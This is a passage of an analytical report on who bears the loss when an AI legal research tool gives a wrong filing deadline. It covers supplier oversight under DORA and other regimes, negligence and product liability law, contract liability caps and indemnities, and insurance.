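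The proposal defines a higher-risk relationship as one that, "if disrupted", could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or material financial harm. An AI tool that gives the wrong deadline in a summary has not been disrupted in the ordinary sense, so a bank could read the definition as covering only outages. The DORA definition is better on this point because it mentions defective performance.

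The proposal would also let banks leave limited-risk services, including legal advice, off their supplier inventories. In the late-filing example, the bank's law firm got its AI tool from an integrator, which got the model from the model provider. If the bank had left the law firm off its inventory, it would have had little reason to ask which AI tools the lawyers used, even though it could have asked that more easily than anything about the model.

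In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial sector, proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, expressly covering generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine the controls, which include managing the risks of third-party AI. This suits the summarising tool better than the American approach does, because a simple tool can still receive a high rating if the firm relies on it so heavily that nobody reads the original rule any more.

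MAS had already published a paper in December 2024 on good practice at several banks. Some banks ran extra tests to compensate for what suppliers would not disclose. Some also updated their contracts to cover performance guarantees, audits and notice when a supplier adds AI to its product. Such notice covers changes that the usual approval process can miss. For example, a bank may have approved a document search tool years before the tool began to write summaries.

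The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, proposed 12 sound practices for AI in June 2026. It can't bind banks or model providers, so any effect will depend on national regulators. In October 2025, it had examined the finance industry's dependence on a few suppliers of generative AI. If many banks use the same model, the same missing exception could make them all file late, and no single bank's checks on its supplier would reveal the shared risk.

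### Overseeing the suppliers themselves

If a few suppliers serve almost every financial firm, regulators can examine them once instead of asking thousands of firms to do it. Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical technology suppliers based on how much a failure would disrupt finance, which firms depend on the supplier and how easily those firms could switch. One of the authorities then leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection or information request, the authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

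The recommendations are not binding, but a company that rejects them has to explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the company's service.

The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group's data business, and several consultancies, data centre operators and telecoms companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis were not on it.

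Some of the designated companies belong to groups that train foundation models (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM), but they are on the list because financial firms depend on their technology services in general. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud gets a service hosted by a company under EU oversight, but Anthropic is not designated. The oversight also mainly covers security and continuity. An inspector might check whether Amazon could restore the service after a power failure, but would have little reason to check whether Claude reads filing rules correctly.

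Britain's regime for "critical third parties" started in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a company if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then set rules for those services, require tests and incident reports, and restrict what the company may supply to financial firms. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, and urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on most.

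In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. The OCC's *2026 Cybersecurity Report* (2026) confirms that the OCC does so, often jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The regulators' latest plans concern "core providers", which run the software that banks use for accounts and payments. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' view that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The same complaint would apply to many AI suppliers, but the regulators' September statement covers core providers to small banks.

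Bank trade groups would like regulators to use the power more. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (May 2026) lists the Act among longer-term ideas, as "a tool for vendor accountability". Banks have an obvious interest in moving some of the scrutiny to their suppliers, but they have a fair point that only the supplier can fix a defect for everybody.

Regulators are paying more attention to AI suppliers, mostly because of concerns about cyberattacks and financial stability. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A model that misreads a rule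 is a smaller danger to the financial system, so regulators are unlikely to designate a model provider for that reason.

### What a small adviser can obtain

Suppose three financial advisers share an office and pay for a general AI assistant on the model provider's standard terms. If they asked for an audit, a tour of the data centre or the right to approve model updates in advance, the provider would almost certainly refuse. The refusal would be partly reasonable, because a provider with 100,000 business customers would face about 400 audits every working day if each customer audited it once a year.

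Much of the detailed law doesn't apply to these advisers. DORA exempts some small investment advisers and small insurance brokers, and the American guidance is for banks. In 2022 the SEC proposed a rule on how investment advisers should check and monitor their outside suppliers, but withdrew it in June 2025. The advisers still owe their clients the same careful advice, but they lack rules that might help them ask suppliers for information.

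The OCC has acknowledged that consolidation among suppliers, including suppliers of AI, leaves many community banks with "reduced negotiating power". The 2023 guidance suggests that banks with little bargaining power could negotiate as a group. Under DORA, a very small firm and its supplier can agree to have an independent third party carry out the audits, although the supplier appoints that third party.

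One organisation could also check a supplier on behalf of everyone. Lucy (2026) reports in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* that the FDIC was in early talks with trade groups about a body that would certify technology companies after voluntary checks. A certificate could settle questions about security, finances and data handling much more cheaply than thousands of separate questionnaires. It would be much less useful for judging accuracy unless the body tested the tool on the buyer's kind of work and retested it after each model change. A small firm might also rely too heavily on the certificate, as TSB's former technology chief did on his supplier's written assurance.

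The advisers can still assess a model without auditing its provider. Large providers publish test results, security reports and retirement dates for old models, which small customers can read. An audit would add little about wrong summaries, because inspecting a data centre doesn't show how the model will interpret a particular rule. The advisers can test this themselves by asking the model about 50 rules they already know well, which might take a day or two.

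Small firms would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and their greatest disadvantage is that they may not know when it has. A large bank can negotiate for notice, or buy direct access to a dated version of the model and keep using it until the provider retires it. Advisers who use an ordinary subscription may find that the default model has changed without notice. Requiring suppliers to announce every model change to all their business customers would cost far less than giving each customer an audit, and would let even a three-person firm know when to test again.

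## Can the person harmed sue the model provider or the integrator?

In the late-filing example, the bank has a good claim against its law firm for the $500,000 it lost. Its claims against the integrator and the model provider are much weaker, mainly because its loss was purely financial.

### The claim against the law firm

A client who sues a lawyer for negligence (legal malpractice in the US) has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Duty is easy to prove here because the bank hired the firm to advise it.

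Breach is almost as easy to prove, since the lawyer relayed a deadline without reading the rule. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a reasonably prudent lawyer should now understand that AI can fabricate authorities, and that using them unchecked is evidence of breach if it causes a client concrete harm. In one of their hypothetical cases, which closely resembles the late filing, a law firm's chatbot gives the wrong time limit for bringing a claim, and deadlines pass.

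To prove causation, the bank must show that it would have filed on time if the lawyer had told it that it had 30 days. Its record of meeting other deadlines would help. Clients whose lawyers mishandle a lawsuit have a harder task, because they usually have to prove that they would have won with a competent lawyer. Roberto Mata would have struggled to prove that, because his claim against Avianca was already too late when his lawyer turned to ChatGPT.

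The loss must also be of the kind that the advice was meant to prevent. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), accountants wrongly told a lender that it could use a particular accounting method, and the lender lost more than £30 million when it had to abandon the strategy built on that advice. The UK Supreme Court held the accountants liable because the advice was meant to guard against that risk, but it halved the damages because the lender had also been negligent. The bank's law firm would ask for a similar reduction, because a compliance officer is expected to know the regulator's rules and could have checked the relevant one.

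The bank may have to bear any part of the $500,000 that is a penalty from the regulator. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket company recover a competition penalty from its own directors and employees. The costs of correcting the filing would be easier to recover.

### Why negligence claims rarely reach the suppliers

English and American courts are wary of claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Judges worry that one mistake could create more liability than any business could plan for. If a tool gave the mistaken 60-day deadline to 1,000 banks and each lost $500,000, the integrator could owe $500 million. But the integrator could have prevented all of that loss with one correction, whereas each law firm could have prevented only its own client's loss.

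The main exception is negligent misstatement. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency asked a bank about a customer's finances, received a favourable reference and lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

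The House of Lords later limited this exception in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). A company that bought shares in another company after reading its audited accounts could not sue the auditors, because they had prepared their report to help shareholders oversee the audited company, not to guide investments. Liability therefore depends partly on the purpose of the statement and on who the speaker expects to rely on it.

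The bank has an argument on both points. An integrator that sells a legal research tool knows that lawyers will use it to advise clients. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, allows claims by a limited group of people if the supplier knows that its customer intends to pass the information on to them. But the integrator can answer that everyone who has a lawyer is too large a group to count as limited. It has never heard of this bank, and the bank relied on its lawyer rather than on the tool.

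In the 1989 American case *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's*, an investment firm also lost money after relying on a published summary that misdescribed the terms of some bonds. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the negligence claim, partly because users know how much depends on the information and can protect themselves by checking it. An AI tool is somewhat different because it answers one subscriber's question, which is closer to personal advice than a reference book that every subscriber reads. If a court accepted this distinction, it would probably help the law firm, which asked the question, more than the bank.

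The model provider is even harder to hold liable, since it may not know that lawyers use its model. It also openly admits that the model fabricates information, which is the model's best-known failing.

**Disclaimers** weaken these claims even when the injured person has never seen them. A notice that users must verify every answer suggests that the integrator did not take responsibility for accuracy. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a business to exclude liability for negligent financial harm only if the exclusion is reasonable. If advertising tells lawyers they can stake their reputation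 on a tool, a disclaimer in the tool's terms should be harder to defend as reasonable.

The lawyer's check gives the suppliers another defence. In the negligence case *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin described a manufacturer's duty for goods that reach the consumer "with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". A legal research tool is meant for lawyers who can examine the answer before it reaches a client, so the integrator would argue that it sold a first draft for an expert to check.

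The bank could reply that the lawyer's failure was foreseeable, and that someone else's foreseeable carelessness does not usually excuse the first careless party. The hundreds of American lawyers in Charlotin's database are good evidence that some users don't check. But this reply deals only with causation, so the bank would still need to show that the integrator had a duty to protect it from financial loss.

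A claim for **failure to warn** has a similar problem, because most suppliers do warn users. American law often lets a drug company meet its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and an integrator could similarly argue that warning the lawyer is enough. The bank's case would be stronger if the integrator's own tests had shown that the tool often misread filing deadlines and the integrator had told nobody, because a general reminder to check the output would not have disclosed that problem. The bank would also have to show that a specific warning would have made this lawyer read the rule.

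The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. In January 2026, it issued a draft statement on AI harms for consultation. The draft starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, so the ordinary law of contract and negligence determines which person or company is. It also covers professionals who use AI or fail to use it, and false statements by chatbots. Such a statement can make the law easier to find, but it can't create a duty to protect others from financial loss where judges have not recognised one.

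### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Purely financial loss is a much smaller obstacle to suing when the person harmed dealt directly with the organisation that deployed the AI. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to another page on the website that said so.

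In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation, Canada's equivalent of negligent misstatement, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

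The decision binds no other court, and the sum was tiny. But it shows that a person suing a deployer may not face these obstacles. Air Canada owed the claimant a duty because he was its customer, and no professional stood between them. The company that built the chatbot was not a party. A law firm that let its clients question an AI tool directly would be in much the same position as the airline, while the integrator would still have no direct relationship with those clients. Whether members of the public can sue a model provider over advice it gives them directly is a separate question.

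### Is a wrong summary a defective product?

The injured person could also sue under product liability law, which may not require proof of carelessness. In the United States, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, so the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Such a claim depends on whether software, or the text it generates, counts as a product.

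American courts have long distinguished ideas from objects when deciding what counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's information was not a product. Earlier courts had treated aircraft navigation charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished them by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use without reading an argument. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

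A legal research tool is partly like a compass and partly like the mushroom book. Searching a database and attaching the right passage is a technical function that can fail, as a compass can, while the summary is text, like the book.

Recent cases about other software follow roughly the same line:

- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim continue against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later settled, so there was no final decision.
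- In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a mother sued social media companies after her 15-year-old son died riding on top of a New York subway train. As Restrepo and colleagues report, a trial court let her product liability and negligence claims about the design of the companies' algorithms survive a motion to dismiss.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that courts have no settled product liability doctrine for AI legal research failures, but think claims against vendors may become viable.

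Convincing a court that the research tool is a product would probably not be enough for the bank to win. Both cases concern a death, and American product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Courts leave financial losses mostly to contract law. A judge could therefore accept that the tool was a defective product and still reject a claim for $500,000 lost because of a late filing.

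### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The most ambitious reform is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when the product does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

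These rules remove almost every obstacle that makes the negligence claim difficult:

| Obstacle for the bank in negligence | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Proving that the supplier was careless | Not needed; a defect is enough |
| The supplier holds the technical evidence | A court can order disclosure, and presume a defect if the supplier refuses |
| The system is too complex to explain | A court can presume the defect or its causal role if proof is excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right |
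| The model provider never dealt with the bank | The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product |
| The lawyer failed to check | A third party's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| The supplier disclaimed liability | A contract cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person |
| The loss is purely financial | Outside the Directive |

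The last row defeats the bank's claim. Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to a "natural person", meaning a human being, and the bank is a company. Article 6 then lists the only types of damage that count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

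A missed deadline causes none of the listed kinds of damage. Recital 24 also includes pure economic loss among the types of damage that "should not by themselves trigger liability". Financial loss does count when it results from a listed kind of damage, which is why the recital says "by themselves". A person injured by a product can therefore claim lost wages, but a person who loses the same wages because of a wrong summary can't.

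An individual client's claim under the Directive would therefore also fail if a wrong summary caused her only a financial loss, such as the loss of her savings. She could claim the cost of restoring family photographs if the tool deleted them, but the bank could claim nothing for the destruction of its entire filing archive, because it used that data professionally.

Even a claimant with a listed injury might have trouble suing over a wrong summary. Under Recital 13, information is not "to be considered a product", so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had similarly held in *VI v Krone* (2021) that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

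The horseradish error closely resembles the 60-day deadline, since both are wrong numbers in otherwise ordinary text. But software that produces a wrong answer has arguably malfunctioned in a way that paper cannot. The Directive also treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, so it sometimes covers information. Courts will have to decide which comparison fits an AI summary better, but they can do so only when a claimant has suffered physical injury, psychological illness or property damage.

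### When the Directive applies, and where

Member states have to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In the original text, this second date was 9 December, which would have left a product launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected it.

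The old rules still apply to products already on sale, which include most of the legal tools law firms use now. A substantial modification can turn an existing tool into a new product. If product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. An integrator that planned from the start to replace its foundation model every few months could argue that it foresaw each replacement.

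Many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found:

| Progress | Number of member states |
|---|---|
| Finished (Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania) | 3 |
| Draft legislation prepared | 12 |
| First steps, no published draft | 7 |
| No known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) | 5 |

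Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, then passed the German law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the Directive itself, because a directive binds only governments until they turn it into national law. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

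National laws will also differ slightly. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith notes that Germany will largely keep this defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence would rarely help with invented citations, because researchers have measured them for years.

The Directive leaves other national claims intact, so the bank's chances also depend on where it sues. German negligence law protects a list of interests that does not include purely financial ones. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, but the harm must be direct and certain. A bank suing an integrator might therefore have a better chance in Paris than in Frankfurt, although the integrator could argue that the lawyer's failure to check made the harm indirect.

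### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for ordinary claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

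Some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In an October 2026 debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left.

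Kokalari's answer doesn't help the bank, because the AI Act provides fines but no compensation. The withdrawn proposal would not have helped it either. One of its recitals excluded cases where an AI system only gave information or advice to a person who then made the decision, on the grounds that the damage could be traced to that person. A new proposal would have to drop this exclusion to cover cases where a lawyer passes on a wrong summary.

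### Dividing the $500,000

Suppose the bank overcame all these obstacles and a court held three companies liable, assigning 60% of the fault to the law firm, 30% to the integrator and 10% to the model provider. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that the AI system itself gets no share. How much the bank can collect from each company depends on the rule for dividing damages.

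Under **several liability**, each company owes only its own share. Under **joint and several liability**, the bank can collect the whole sum from any one company, which can then pursue the others for their shares. In some US states, only a company with most of the fault can be made to pay the whole sum.

| Rule | Law firm (60%) | Integrator (30%) | Model provider (10%) | Bank receives if the integrator is bankrupt |
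|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $300,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Joint and several | Up to $500,000 | Up to $500,000 | Up to $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several only at 51% fault or more | Up to $500,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Under either rule, the bank receives no more than $500,000. The rules mainly determine who bears the loss when one of the companies can't pay. The bank bears it under several liability, while the companies that can pay bear it under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability protects injured people better, but it can be harsh on a wealthy company with little fault. For example, a model provider with 1% of the fault could have to pay the full $500,000 if the law firm and the integrator were both insolvent.

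The bank's own fault can also reduce its compensation or defeat its claim. If a court found it 10% responsible for not reading the rule, most legal systems would reduce its compensation to $450,000. A few US states still follow contributory negligence, under which any fault by the injured person can defeat the whole claim. Others bar the claim only when the injured person's share of the fault reaches about half.

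Nguyen and colleagues report that a 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides liability between the developers of AI systems and the customers who deploy them according to their relative fault. It applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law, and only where a covered automated system materially influenced a "consequential" decision about someone. It could apply to a lender whose scoring tool rejected applicants because of their race. If the damages were $100,000 and the tool's developer bore 30% of the fault, the developer's share would be $30,000. The law would not help a bank that files late because of a wrong summary, since the bank has not suffered discrimination.

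In most cases like the late filing, the law firm would probably be the only company liable to the bank, and it would owe the full $500,000 less any reduction for the bank's own fault. In England, the firm could claim a contribution only from someone who was also liable to the bank for the same damage. If the integrator owed the bank no duty, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the integrator to recover any of the money.

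## How do contracts and insurance move the loss between the parties?

Under published contracts, a law firm can recover very little from the integrator, and the integrator can recover very little from the model provider. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those terms usually stay private.

### What the suppliers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a company that builds a product on Claude must decide whether the output suits its purpose and when a person should review it. It must also warn its users to check factual statements independently. A legal research tool may therefore carry such a warning because the model provider's contract requires it. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 likewise makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to such terms, reports that a newer version took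 effect in January 2026, so the wording may have changed.

Integrators put the same duty on law firms. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) make users responsible for verifying what they find in its services. Thomson Reuters (2023) states in its general terms for US customers that it does not give legal or financial advice and that customers are responsible for the accuracy of any output. Luminance, another legal AI company, has a similar notice, its *AI and Legal Disclaimer*, and adds terms for customers who use LexisNexis' Protégé through its product.

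| Supplier | Promise about accuracy | Most it will pay | What its indemnity covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Fees from the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | The service matches its documentation; nothing about the output | Payments from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Intellectual property claims |
| LexisNexis | None | Direct damages or 12 months' payments, whichever is less | Intellectual property claims |
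| Thomson Reuters | The service matches its documentation; the remedy is repair or replacement | 12 months' charges for all claims in a calendar year, except for reckless or wilful conduct | Intellectual property claims |

The caps on liability don't apply to the indemnities from Anthropic, OpenAI and Thomson Reuters. If a publisher sues a customer because a summary copied its textbook, the supplier may have to pay the whole claim. But the indemnities don't cover the customer if a bank sues because the summary gave the wrong deadline. Suppliers probably make this distinction because the model provider chose the training data, while the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it.

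Even the copyright protection does not cover all output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that a customer has combined with other companies' products, and a legal research tool combines the model's output with a legal database.

If a contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, a lawyer who pays $200 a month for a tool could recover at most $2,400. The vendor's advertising is unlikely to help the lawyer. Thomson Reuters tells customers that they can stake their reputation on CoCounsel Legal's output, but under its general terms customers agree that they did not rely on any promise outside the contract.

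### Conditions on legal and financial advice

Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) bars customers from using its AI to help give legal, financial or tax advice unless a licensed or qualified professional reviews the output first. If the integrator in the late-filing example had the same policy, the lawyer would have broken the contract by forwarding the summary unchecked, and the integrator could blame the firm for misusing the tool as well as for being careless.

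OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid customers to automate high-stakes legal and financial actions without human review. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, model makers use such terms to shift liability to users. The conditions are still sensible and match what professional bodies expect, but they place no burden on the supplier.

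Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a stricter rule for advice to individuals. A qualified person must review the advice and "remains responsible for the accuracy", and the individual must be told that AI helped produce it. The rule does not cover internal research and summaries, or advice to a bank. A lawyer who sends a home buyer AI-written advice would have to disclose the use of AI, although the professional bodies do not generally require disclosure.

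The model provider has no contract with that lawyer, but the integrator can pass the provider's rules on to its customers. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) require customers to follow the applicable usage policies of the companies whose models Thomson Reuters uses. A law firm may therefore have to follow several companies' rules for one subscription.

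### When the customer has to compensate the supplier

A customer may also have to indemnify its supplier. Under the May 2025 agreement, an integrator must compensate OpenAI for third-party claims related to the integrator's application, and the cap does not apply. If the bank sued OpenAI over a legal research tool, the tool's maker could have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees.

Thomson Reuters has a similar clause for claims by anyone who receives the benefit of its services through a customer, which appears to include a law firm's clients. Suppose a court ordered the integrator to pay the bank $150,000 for the integrator's share of the fault. Under such a clause, the integrator could seek the full amount from the firm, while the firm's claim against the integrator would still be capped. But New York law governs the Thomson Reuters contract, and courts there enforce an indemnity for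 a company's own negligence only if the parties clearly intended one.

A law firm can't easily protect itself from its client in the same way. The American Model Rules bar lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal representation for that agreement.

### The $500,000 loss with caps

The following figures are invented. The law firm pays the integrator $60,000 a year, and the integrator, a small company, pays the model provider $20,000. Each contract caps liability at a year's fees. The bank recovers the full $500,000 from the law firm, which recovers $60,000 from the integrator, which recovers $20,000 from the model provider. The final shares are:

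- law firm and its insurer: $500,000 − $60,000 = $440,000
- integrator: $60,000 − $20,000 = $40,000
- model provider: $20,000

If the three companies had instead paid in proportion to their fault (60%, 30% and 10%), the law firm would have borne $300,000. The caps therefore move $140,000 from the suppliers to the firm and its insurer.

| Integrator's cap | Model provider's cap | Law firm and insurer bear | Integrator bears | Model provider bears |
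|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $20,000 | $440,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| $60,000 | $200,000 | $440,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| $120,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| $600,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $480,000 | $20,000 |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

Raising the model provider's liability cap alone doesn't help the law firm, because the firm can recover only what the integrator owes it. Raising the integrator's cap alone could bankrupt a small integrator, and the firm would then recover little of what it was owed.

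The caps also affect whether anyone fixes the tool. Suppose the integrator could prevent one such loss a year by spending $100,000 on a feature that shows the original text beside every deadline. With the lowest caps, the feature would save the integrator only $40,000 in liability, so the integrator would need another reason to build it, such as keeping customers. If the integrator's cap were $600,000 and the provider's cap stayed the same, the feature would save the integrator $480,000.

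Suppliers can reasonably object to high liability caps because one error could affect many customers at once. If one customer in 200 had a $500,000 claim each year, full compensation would cost an average of $2,500 per customer, or about 4% of a $60,000 subscription, which seems affordable. But if one faulty summary led to a claim of that size from all 200 customers in the same week, the total would be $100 million, and a small integrator could not survive that.

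The law firm might not even recover the $60,000. All four suppliers exclude "consequential" damages, meaning losses that follow less directly from the breach, and an integrator would argue that the firm's payment to its client is such a loss. LexisNexis also denies liability for any loss from errors in its services. Thomson Reuters won't pay penalties that a regulator imposes, which could be part of the bank's loss. If such an argument succeeded, the firm and its insurer would bear the full $500,000.

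### When a court may refuse to apply a cap

In many English business contracts, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires the supplier to prove that a cap on its liability is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power and, where the contract sets a maximum sum, the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself.

In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council used ICL's software to count the people who would pay a local tax. The software overstated the number, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000, although the company had £50 million of insurance. The trial judge held the cap unreasonable. The Court of Appeal agreed but reduced the damages for another reason.

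In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), by contrast, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits on its liability because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract. A law firm is more like Watford than the council, because it can be expected to understand a contract. If every major supplier offered a similar cap, the firm's best argument against the cap would be that it had no real choice.

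A supplier can't settle whether its terms are fair by having the customer agree that they are. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2025) sets its liability for a trial version of an AI product at nil, and its terms have both parties acknowledge that this is reasonable. An English court applying the 1977 Act would still decide for itself whether it was reasonable.

A supplier can often avoid the Act by choosing another country's law. Under Anthropic's terms, British customers agree to Irish law and to arbitration in Dublin. The Act would still apply if Anthropic had chosen Irish law mainly to escape it, but that would be hard to prove because the customer's contract is with Anthropic's Irish company.

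American courts generally enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses. In New York, however, a company can't use a cap to limit its liability for gross negligence to a nominal sum. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a burning skyscraper, and New York's highest court held that the company's contract would not protect it if the dispatcher's conduct was grossly negligent. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury.

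These exceptions wouldn't help a law firm whose research tool made an ordinary mistake. They might help if the integrator's managers had sold the tool knowing that it often misread deadlines.

### Deloitte's refund

A customer can sometimes get money back without going to court. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to write a report related to the welfare system for about A$440,000. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, then warned that it contained fabricated references, according to Newsday (2025).

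In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) counted three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment in Deloitte's report. In October, Deloitte published a corrected version without more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, and disclosed in it that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025).

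Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. That is about 22% of the contract's original value. The government didn't have to prove in court that the false references had caused it a loss, and it kept the corrected report. It was also a large customer that could give future work to Deloitte's competitors, unlike a home buyer with a bad lease summary.

A refund makes sense when the main problem is that the customer paid for poor work, but it is much less useful once the customer has acted on that work. If the law firm in the late-filing example had charged $5,000 for its advice and refunded all of it, the bank would still have lost $495,000.

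### Does professional indemnity insurance cover an unchecked answer?

Professional indemnity insurance, which American lawyers usually call malpractice insurance, pays clients' claims over careless work and the cost of defending against them. A lawyer who forwards an AI summary without reading the rule it summarizes has been careless in an ordinary way, so a standard policy without an AI exclusion would normally cover the claim.

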